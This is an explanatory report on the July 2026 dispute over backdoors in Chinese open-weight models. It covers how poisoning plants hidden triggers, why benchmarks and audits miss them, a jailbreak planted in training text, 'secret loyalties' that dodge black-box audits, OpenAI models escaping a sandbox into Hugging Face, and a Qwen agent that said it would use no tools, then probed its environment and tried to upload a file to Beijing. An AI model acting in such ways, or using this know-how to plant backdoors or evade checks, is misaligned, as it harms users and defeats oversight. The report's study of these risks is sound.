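# The July 2026 dispute over backdoors in Chinese open-weight AI models

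## The July 2026 exchange between Bessent and Huang

In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, publicly disagreed about Chinese artificial intelligence models. On 21 July Bessent threatened the models' developers with sanctions. A few hours later Huang told an interviewer that American companies should be free to use the models and that the fear of "backdoors" in them was a misconception. The dispute arose over Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had announced five days earlier and promised to let anyone download.

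Strictly speaking, a backdoor in an AI model is deliberately built-in behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger, such as a particular word or date, appears in the input. People in the July dispute used the word more loosely. Some meant a channel through which information could flow to China, and others meant any weakness that the Chinese government could exploit. In the remarks that news outlets reported, Bessent complained about theft and did not use the word "backdoor".

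### Open weights and hosted services

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds to text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on servers they control, and customers pay to send text and receive answers. Other developers publish the weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the technology industry, defines open-weight models as those that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Bessent, Huang and much of the press said "open source" instead. That term overstates what most developers release, because they usually withhold the training data, so outsiders can see every weight without knowing what examples produced it.

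The dispute centers on how people access a Chinese model. Someone who uses Moonshot's app or programming interface (API) is using a hosted service. Their text goes to servers Moonshot chooses, and Moonshot can read it and change the model at any time. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on computers they own or rent is self-hosting. Moonshot then receives no data unless the surrounding software sends it, and the model stays the same unless the user changes it.

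Many Americans use Chinese models through a US company that has downloaded the weights and built a product on them. In a letter of 29 July to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) gave two examples, an Airbnb chatbot that runs on Alibaba's Qwen and a Cursor coding agent based on Kimi. Airbnb's customers are using a hosted service run by an American company, and they may not know where the model came from.

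According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (2026), closed models are easier to deploy because the developer maintains them, while self-hosted open models can require powerful computers and continuing upkeep but offer lower prices at high volume and more control over sensitive data. An incident that same month showed the value of that control. OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and had broken into Hugging Face, an American company that distributes AI models. Hugging Face wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions of the attackers, but the safety filters of the leading closed models blocked the work because the logs contained real attack code. According to Uren, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), the company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer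 Z.ai, on its own hardware, so none of the sensitive data left its premises.

A downloaded model therefore runs day to day without its maker's involvement, but it keeps whatever training put into its weights. The weights respond to the same input in the same way on a server in Texas as on one in Beijing. Someone who asks whether a downloaded Chinese model is "a backdoor to China" may be asking about its connection to China or about its behaviour, and the two questions can have different answers.

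### From the announcement of Kimi K3 to the release of its weights

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Quartz (2026) reported that it had 2.8 trillion weights, making it the largest open-weight model so far, and that Moonshot claimed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 surpassed it overall. It ranked first, second or third on independent indexes. It was cheap by American standards, at $15 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output against $50 for Fable 5, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, though another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, cost 87 cents. Shares in Nvidia and other chip companies fell as investors wondered whether cheap models would reduce demand for hardware.

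Moonshot held back K3's weights until 27 July, so outsiders could use the model only as a hosted service throughout the exchange between Bessent and Huang. Huang's remarks about downloaded models therefore did not yet apply to K3, which had set off the argument. They did apply to earlier Kimi models and to those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which American companies were already running.

Before K3 appeared, an unnamed senior White House official had already left open the possibility of executive action on Chinese open models, according to Semafor. On 20 July, Axios reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced ones. SiliconANGLE noted in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) that officials had distanced themselves from the Axios report, and that sanctions would be the first US measure aimed directly at China's model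 makers. Earlier measures had restricted their access to chips.

Bessent spoke on Fox Business on Tuesday 21 July. Huang gave his interview to Axios later that day, at the opening of a factory in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese company Wistron builds AI equipment for Nvidia. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot by name of copying an American model. Bessent then wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" where Chinese firms' conduct crossed the line into theft. American companies need a licence to trade controlled goods and technology with foreign organisations on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register. On 23 July the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, published a joint evaluation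 of K3's cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported its conclusion that K3 performed significantly below other frontier models. That finding concerns how well K3 can attack computer systems on request, and doesn't establish whether K3 is safe for the company that runs it.

On Friday 24 July Huang wrote his first post on X to share the open letter. It then had 25 signers, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the security company CrowdStrike. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer cannot recall weights after release and modified copies are hard to trace. The letter does not use the words "China" or "backdoor". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google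 and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. The letter eventually had more than 270 signers by Microsoft's count, but Anthropic did not sign.

Moonshot published the weights of K3 on Monday 27 July, together with tools for running the model efficiently. Feng reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026) that developers anywhere, including in the United States, could now use, copy, modify and redistribute it. Neither Moonshot nor the US government could control those copies afterwards.

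### Bessent's charge of theft

Bessent's accusation concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The developer's model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the original cost. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but doing it to a competitor's model can violate the competitor's terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this, as Yildirim recounted in *US Treasury Chief Threatens Sanctions on Chinese AI Labs* (2026). OpenAI made a similar charge against DeepSeek at about the same time.

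On Fox Business, Bessent said that the administration supported open-source models but not "IP theft". MeriTalk, which covers government technology, published the fullest account of his remarks. He said Chinese developers had made "hundreds of millions of hits" on American models to reconstruct their code and thought process, and he compared the result to counterfeit goods. As evidence, he cited "watermarks" of US models that he said officials were finding on many Chinese ones. He also said companies deploying Chinese models might have to tell their customers.

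In AI research, a watermark is usually a faint statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output to recognise the text later. If a second model trains on enough of that text, its own output can show traces of the pattern. Bessent may have meant this, or something cruder, such as a Chinese model that calls itself Claude when asked its name. In the reported remarks, he named no model and did not explain how officials had detected the watermarks.

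Kratsios was more specific the next day, writing that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 and had built an internal platform for switching quickly between methods of access "to avoid detection", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. He distinguished this from "legitimate" distillation, which he said plays a vital role in open innovation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Some Americans doubted that distillation explained much. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models derived from his company's. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation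 could explain away K3's performance. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called it "a very small factor" and said everyone does it, according to The Next Web's *Washington wants to sanction Chinese AI for 'theft'*.

Whoever is right, the charge has little to do with backdoors. Proof that K3 learned from Fable's answers would show where some of its ability came from, but not whether Moonshot had added anything hidden. Sanctions for theft would likewise depend on whether a developer had distilled another company's model, regardless of whether its own weights contained a backdoor.

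### Who made the security case

Other people made the argument that Huang rejected, and those inside the government mostly spoke anonymously. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quoted a source familiar with government discussions who described, as an alternative to a ban, a push to highlight "potential backdoors and lack of security" in Chinese models while encouraging American open ones. The source did not mention any backdoor that the government had found.

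The same report disclosed the strictest condition that the White House is known to have considered. Under a draft idea for an executive order, US companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. A company like Cursor would have had to guarantee the security of weights that someone else had trained on data it had never seen. The White House had considered the order in 2025, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) confirmed in August, but some later coverage gave the impression that it was still under consideration in July 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez repeated the proposal without a date and described it as covering companies that wished to "use" Chinese models, a much larger group than those that host them.

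It was one of several efforts that year. The Commerce Department weighed putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers. The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered an advisory that would in practice have discouraged companies from using Chinese models. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of these. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and the release of K3 revived the effort. This account comes from unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered Axios's request for comment.

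Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, stated the fear more directly than any other member of Congress: "Backdoors may be embedded into open weight Chinese models, and auditing produces limited assurances." He was using "backdoors" in the strict sense, or close to it, and his remark about auditing anticipates Huang's reply that outsiders can check. He cited no source for that sentence. He also made a separate complaint, citing the contractor Booz Allen, that Chinese models produce more vulnerable code when the user is American. He asked the administration to extend existing federal bans on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and to forbid government contractors from using them.

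The American laboratories' position is less clear. Their executives were warning that Chinese models could pose vast security risks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that MeriTalk summarised. Yet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not mention backdoors when he set out his position in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He wrote that whether American businesses used the models would make no difference to that danger. He also feared that criminals or terrorists would use capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models might have serious alignment problems, meaning goals or behaviour their developers did not intend. He argued that open weights make this worse because nobody can withdraw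 them, but that banning law-abiding companies from using them would not help. He said that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban, and called for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

Journalists often treated these worries as one. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang argues American companies should be allowed to use Chinese AI* described the concern as "vulnerabilities that the Chinese government can use to attack American interests", which could mean a planted trigger, careless code or a model that strangers can easily manipulate. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote of fears that China could use the models for surveillance, a risk that applies far more to a service hosted in China than to a model file on an American server.

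### Huang's argument

When Mike Allen of Axios asked about American companies and Chinese models, Huang said it was a misconception that there are "backdoors that are somehow connected to China in some way". His wording fits a denial that downloaded models report back to Beijing. That would be a strong point, since weights are numbers and cannot open a network connection by themselves. But Huang was responding to the security worry in general, and the reasons he gave go beyond network connections. They amount to four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

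Huang said users can change the model: "You can fine-tune it," and "you can guardrail it as you desire." Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change how a finished model behaves. A guardrail is a rule or filter that blocks unwanted requests or answers. To defend against a deliberate backdoor, the new training would have to overwrite a behaviour the user has never seen, or a filter would have to recognise that behaviour when it appears.

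Companies can run a model in a sandbox, a secure environment where they control what it can access, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*. This defence works even if nobody knows what is in the weights, because a model without access to a network or confidential files can do little harm with either. It is weaker for the agents that customers want, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. An agent is useful because it can read email or edit code, and every such permission is an opening in the sandbox. A sandbox also does not correct a false answer or flawed code that a person then uses outside it.

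Huang also suggested that openness makes AI more secure because outside researchers can inspect the models, expose weaknesses and build defences. The signers of the open letter made a similar argument by comparing open-weight models to open-source software, which many people have examined for decades. The comparison holds only in part, because a trained person can read source code, whereas weights are numbers whose effects researchers learn mainly by running the model and observing its behaviour, with some help from techniques for studying its internal workings. Amodei, who agreed with much of the letter, disputed its assertion that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

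Huang's last claim was that if everything became a single model, the world would have "one single point of attack, one single source of failure" and be much more vulnerable. This argument concerns the market as a whole, so it could be correct even if a particular Chinese model contained a backdoor. It could also count against Huang's conclusion if a large share of American companies built on the same Chinese model. Cotton cited an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of US startups build applications on Chinese models, though these come from several developers.

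In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had summoned Nvidia itself to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The Chinese concerns were about location tracking and remote shutdown, which would be built into hardware or its supporting software, so the episode has no direct bearing on what a developer can hide in a model's weights.

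### Commercial interests

Huang acknowledged that Nvidia stood to gain. "Free AI should be great for chips," he told Axios, because cheaper models mean more use and therefore more computers to sell. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, added that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips, and that companies running open models could one day replace them as customers. Nvidia also had business at stake with the government. It had won approval to resume exports of some AI chips to China, and on 22 July Kratsios said that Moonshot had probably trained its models on Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department told Axios that it was investigating possible export violations involving Nvidia's Blackwell chips (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*).

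Many of the letter's other signers buy models or sell what is needed to run them. Replit, which offers a programming service built on other companies' AI, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" on the industry.

On the opposing side, OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to models that only they hold, and both were preparing to go public when a rival appeared at less than a third of Fable 5's price. One of Axios's sources said that leading laboratories or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, publicly made the same accusation, writing that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Amodei's statement contradicts this for Anthropic, and OpenAI signed the letter. Forlini thought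 OpenAI might fear a precedent, since the government had already delayed one of OpenAI's releases and in June had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. The subjects included export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards.

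## How a hidden trigger can be built into a model

The strict definition of a backdoor compares the backdoored model with the one that the same training would have produced without tampering. On ordinary inputs, the two models' responses look alike. When the trigger is added to an input, the backdoored model shows the behaviour the attacker chose, while the other model does not. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the definition describes how each model usually responds over many attempts.

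*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses three percentages to measure how well a backdoor fits this description. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs on which the planted behaviour does not appear. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally. An attacker wants all three close to 100 per cent, since a backdoor that activates by accident is likely to attract attention.

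The trigger can be a nonsense word that nobody would type by chance, or a circumstance. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, used the date as its trigger and noted that any condition a model can read from its context, such as a region, an account or a topic, could serve instead. A downloaded model has no clock, but the software around it often gives it the date, the user's name and the contents of open files.

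A backdoor also differs from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Someone deliberately trains a backdoor into a model, while jailbreaks usually exploit unintended weaknesses.

### Training and testing a backdoor

Anyone who can add examples to a model's training can try to build a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did so with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They wanted it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Their training examples were harmful questions with refusals, an equal number of harmful questions with the trigger and full answers, and harmless questions with ordinary answers.

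The training examples must include refusals as well as harmful answers. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make the responses in the examples more likely. If every harmful question came with a full answer, the model would learn to answer all harmful questions, and the first tester to ask one would notice. If only the questions containing the trigger come with full answers and the rest come with refusals, the model learns to rely on the trigger to decide which response to give. The same weights produce both the ordinary answers and the planted behaviour, so the finished file contains no separate backdoor code for an inspector to find.

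After this fine-tuning, the model still refused harmful questions when the trigger was absent but answered them when it was present. It also performed about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The team found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed American model, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

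Normal test scores are weak evidence against a backdoor. A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions. If none of the questions contains the trigger, the backdoor cannot affect the score. If one question in a thousand contains it, the score falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The *SilentCall* researchers trained open-weight models used as agents to make a hidden tool call when the date met a condition, and benchmarks did not detect it. They tested two model sizes from one family, with one trigger and one hidden action.

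### A coding model that writes a hidden flaw

Suppose a company uses a model to write the software that controls access to customers' accounts. Someone has trained the model on two sets of examples. In the first set, the surrounding code is ordinary, and the sample answer checks on every request whether the user is allowed to see the account. In the second, the surrounding code contains a marker, perhaps a naming style common among US government contractors, and the sample answer skips the check in one rare situation. Both versions run and pass the tests that programmers usually write. A reviewer who spotted the omission would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, because human programmers also make it.

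*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a fictional scenario involving such a model. In 2028, Chinese intelligence operatives poison a leading AI company's coding agent so that it adds exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American software environment. The bugs are of types also found in ordinary code, such as errors that depend on the timing of two operations, and they are rare enough to keep the overall bug rate within the normal range. Researchers discover the tampering nine months later, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe.

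A broad trigger, such as any sign of American code, reaches many targets, but it may go off during testing, and anyone who compares the code the model writes for American and Chinese customers can measure the difference. A narrow trigger, such as one company's name, is much harder to find by chance, but the attacker has to be sure it will appear in the target's files. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that spies inside the target organisation could put it there.

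### Who could plant a backdoor

A model's developer can plant a backdoor most easily, because it chooses the training data, can repeat the training until the backdoor works, and can check that ordinary behaviour is intact. It also decides what to publish. The outside researchers Huang relies on rarely see the training examples, which would show most clearly that a backdoor had been planted.

An insider is an employee or contractor who tampers with the model without the company's approval. Banerjee and Aarne think an insider's best opportunity comes after pretraining, the initial training on a vast body of text. Developers then train the model on smaller, mostly private sets of examples to make it helpful and safe. An insider can study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them, and companies may vet this data less strictly than text from the web.

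Filtering may fail even when the defender knows what to look for. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judge could not pick out the poisoned examples even when given a full explanation of the attack. They also cite work on "inductive backdoors", which a model acquires by generalising from its training, so neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the data.

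An attacker outside the company can only put text where the company's data collectors may find it, an approach Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray". Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. But the attacker can't know whether the text will survive filtering, enter the training data or have the intended effect.

Someone can also tamper with a model after its release. Volunteers and companies quickly repackage popular models in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers, and many people who run models locally use those copies. *SilentCall* warned that whoever makes such a copy can train a backdoor into it. A checksum, which is a digital fingerprint of the file, can show whether a download matches the developer's original, but not whether the original contains a backdoor.

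The risk from altered copies is different from the risk from Chinese developers, though the two are easy to confuse. In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) called backdoored models an established feature of the open-weight landscape. He cited the security company Protect AI, which had flagged more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and a suspicious file may have nothing to do with a model's weights. The count is a reason for caution about where a copy comes from, but it isn't evidence about what Alibaba or Moonshot put into their own releases.

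### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether an outsider must control a fixed share of the training data to poison a model, as researchers used to assume. That would make large models harder to poison, because they learn from more text. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Including repeated runs and runs with different amounts of clean text, they trained 72 models.

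Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted models trained on these documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Text was visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50.

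The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents, which one person could write or generate, contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent, which would have meant roughly 155,000 documents of that length in the same training run.

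The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than the behaviour in the coding example. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that earlier work had found it harder to backdoor code than to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing policy in a frontier model. Kimi K3 is more than 200 times as large as the biggest model in the experiment.

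It is also unclear whether such a backdoor would survive the rest of a commercial developer's training. In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then trained it further on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, and they wrote that they had not demonstrated a successful attack from start to finish.

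Banerjee and Aarne go further and take the study as a sign that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. A separate study of 24 models by Bowen and colleagues offers some support, since larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones. Still, no experiment of this kind has used a model as large as K3. The 250-document figure also has little bearing on a dishonest developer, who can add as many examples as it likes. It matters most for outsiders, who can target any company that trains on the public web, in China or the United States.

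### Planted text and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known claim that an outsider poisoned a commercial model concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. A pseudonymous hacker called Pliny the Liberator, known for publishing jailbreaks, kept a collection of them for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. In January 2025, users found that R1 would drop its restrictions if they told it to look up what Pliny had written about "liberating" models and then do the same to itself. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reported that this worked without a live internet connection and concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the GitHub collection. The timing seemed to fit a prediction, made in an online discussion in July 2024, that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

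That conclusion is an inference from R1's behaviour. Figueroa and Pliny had no access to DeepSeek's training data, and they did not report comparing the prompt with similar ones that named someone else. Most common jailbreaks worked on R1 in US government tests, so this one might have worked without any special exposure to Pliny's work. Even if the collection was in the training data, R1 may have learned what jailbreaks look like from the many copies and discussions of them online.

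Pliny produced a similar result with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max by a different method. According to The Stack, a technology news site, he said that the model's search tool had fetched instructions he had placed on the web months earlier. That attack relied on text the model read while answering and required no change to the weights. The two methods can look the same to a user, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that R1 worked offline.

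Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless present the DeepSeek case as a successful backdoor and as proof that such attacks are already happening. If they are right, DeepSeek was the victim, because someone outside the company planted the text and the user had to type the trigger deliberately to get answers that DeepSeek meant to block. The case would show that public text can alter a Chinese model's behaviour without the developer noticing, but it is not evidence that a Chinese developer hid something from its users.

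### From political bias to secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests. Banerjee and Aarne divide subversion into three levels, ranked mainly by how hard they are to detect.

Systematic ideological bias is the level that concerns them least. A model with a consistent slant in favour of the Chinese Communist Party could do considerable harm if millions of people relied on it. But the slant appears whenever someone asks about a relevant subject, so evaluators can find it by asking many political questions. Removing it is harder, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The political censorship that researchers have documented in Chinese models belongs at this level, although people often include it when they talk about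 backdoors.

Banerjee and Aarne rank basic backdoors higher because the behaviour can stay dormant during evaluation and appear only in use. Such backdoors are also technically feasible now. Besides insecure code, they give the example of a military drone that works normally until it detects a certain visual marker, then fails to engage its target.

"Secret loyalties" are at the top. A model with a secret loyalty would work for the attacker across many situations, without waiting for a trigger, and would adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery. An attacker might use the same poisoning methods as for a simple backdoor, but the model would have to be capable enough to plan on the attacker's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time of writing lacked the necessary awareness and independence but might soon acquire them.

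Researchers have since built a limited version, described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They gave models a narrow loyalty to a particular party and found that it could escape audits based on questioning the model from outside. The threats in the ranking are therefore at different stages of development, and evidence for the lowest level should not count as evidence for the others.

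### The argument from motive

Much of the suspicion of Chinese models comes from the state's power over the companies that make them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence work. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) argued that Chinese companies can't legally or politically refuse a request from the party. He added that rules from 2023 give the authorities access to training data and model weights, and that developers must pass a security assessment before releasing a product to the public.

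The whole argument is that the Chinese government would gain from hidden access to American software, that it can compel the developers to help, that the developers control all of the training, and that outsiders have no reliable way to find a well-made backdoor. The conclusion is that a careful buyer should assume one may be there.

The law gives the state a way to compel a developer, but it doesn't show that an intelligence agency has asked for a backdoor or that a developer has supplied one. The phrase Remler and Fedasiuk quote imposes a general duty to assist. Fedasiuk applies it mostly to data that users send to servers in China, where a company could comply by handing over records it already has. Building a secret behaviour into a public product would take much more work.

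A common reply is that discovery would ruin the developer's market. Fedasiuk put downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at more than 700 million. If someone found a deliberate backdoor in one of them, anyone with a copy could repeat the test, and Alibaba could not withdraw the evidence. Customers would have reason to distrust its other models, and probably those of its Chinese competitors. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers, but they also expect fear of diplomatic consequences and retaliation to restrain those states.

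This makes a crude or frequently active backdoor a poor choice. It applies less to a narrow one that an intelligence service saves for an important target or a military crisis, because the agency that ordered it would not bear the developer's commercial losses and could deny responsibility if the flaw looked like a programming mistake. A hosted service would be a safer way to do this, because the operator can change the model for one customer and change it back without anyone else having a copy.

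Others reply that American models are vulnerable too. Fedasiuk, who favours tighter rules on Chinese AI, conceded that the difficulty of auditing models is "not about China, but about AI as a technology". Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* similarly argues that Qwen and DeepSeek present essentially the same technical problem as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Users of any of these models have to make sure that they have the right file and that nobody has tampered with it. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, Chinese operatives poison an American company's model, so choosing an American model would not have protected anyone. They also warn that executives at AI companies, who have the authority to override internal controls, could plant secret loyalties for their own purposes.

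The comparison works well for outsiders, fairly well for insiders, and less well for developers acting on government orders. To poison an American model, Chinese intelligence would have to break in, recruit someone, or plant data in public sources and hope the developer trained on it. It could ask a Chinese developer directly, and the company's engineers could keep trying until the backdoor worked. The motive argument is therefore a reason to examine Chinese models more closely, especially for sensitive work, but it can't replace that examination.

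### Public evidence of a deliberate backdoor

Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World found that, as of early August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (5 August 2026). Earlier, the security company HiddenLayer analysed DeepSeek-R1 and found no evidence of country-specific backdoors, according to Gradient Flow. These findings are useful but limited, since analysing one model reveals little about others and a good backdoor is designed to escape notice.

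Tests of coding models have come closer to the example above. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports that the models it tested "did not generate backdoors" in the software they wrote, but three of four Chinese models repeatedly produced exploitable flaws, especially when the user seemed to work for the US government. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reported a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Luria's company, Hirundo, attributed the pattern to the model's political alignment and offers a modified version without it. Both reports describe a change in how often flaws occur, but neither shows that anyone planted that tendency.

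In October 2026, The Datatech Times published *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs*. The title doesn't mention a Chinese developer. A security company's demonstration that open-weight models can carry a backdoor would not show that a developer had shipped one.

The closest candidate came on 26 October, when the Canadian AI company Cohere, which sells its own models, said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for catching malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, read the network settings and tried to send a short placeholder text to an Alibaba Cloud storage address.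 The attempt failed because Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection.

Cohere warned that on a normally connected computer the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed". Its executive Nick Frosst said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). The incident complicates Huang's assurance that the models have no connection to China. Model weights cannot contact a server by themselves, but an agent running on them can try if it has a code terminal and network access.

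The evidence for a deliberate backdoor is weaker. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a normal answer when Cohere repeated the test. Nobody has identified a trigger. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate, and researchers TechCrunch consulted thought a quirk of training was more likely. For example, a model trained on tasks that used Alibaba's own systems might have learned to send files to Alibaba's storage service.

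*Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), published three days later by the security company Check Point, describes 64 replays of the incident. Replays can show how readily a model repeats an action from the same starting point, but not why its training produced that tendency. Wes (2026) reviewed the case on 12 November in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* and found that no transfer of data had been established. To confirm a backdoor, investigators would need to find a condition that reliably sets off the upload and evidence that someone trained the model to respond to it.

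## Whether testing, fine-tuning and sandboxes protect the user

Cohere had a strange upload to start from, but a company choosing a Chinese model usually has only the file and the developer's description of it. Huang assured such companies that outsiders can inspect the model, that the companies themselves can retrain it and run it in a sandbox, and that many models are safer than one. Researchers have measured how often inspection and retraining work on models in which they planted triggers themselves.

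### Reading weights and reading source code

A programmer who adds a backdoor to ordinary software by hiding a master password has to write a line of code that compares the user's input with that password, and a reviewer who reaches the line can see what it does. A model's weights are numbers, with no such lines to read, and the same weights help produce answers about cooking and about network security. A reviewer who finds that one weight is 0.0173 therefore learns nothing about when the model will misbehave.

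Source code also usually comes with a record of who changed it and when, but an open-weight release can leave the model's development history hidden, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Anyone who inspects Kimi K3 therefore works from the finished model. They can run it and read its answers, record the intermediate values it computes (its activations), or compare its weights with another model's.

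### What clean tests can establish

The simplest test is to ask the model many questions and look for bad answers. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 30,250 trials without a failure, that limit is about 1 in 10,000.

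Testing can still miss rare behaviour. Cohere gave an upper limit of once in 100,000 calls for the Qwen upload attempt. At that rate, 30,250 trials would miss it about three times in four, and a tester would need some 300,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

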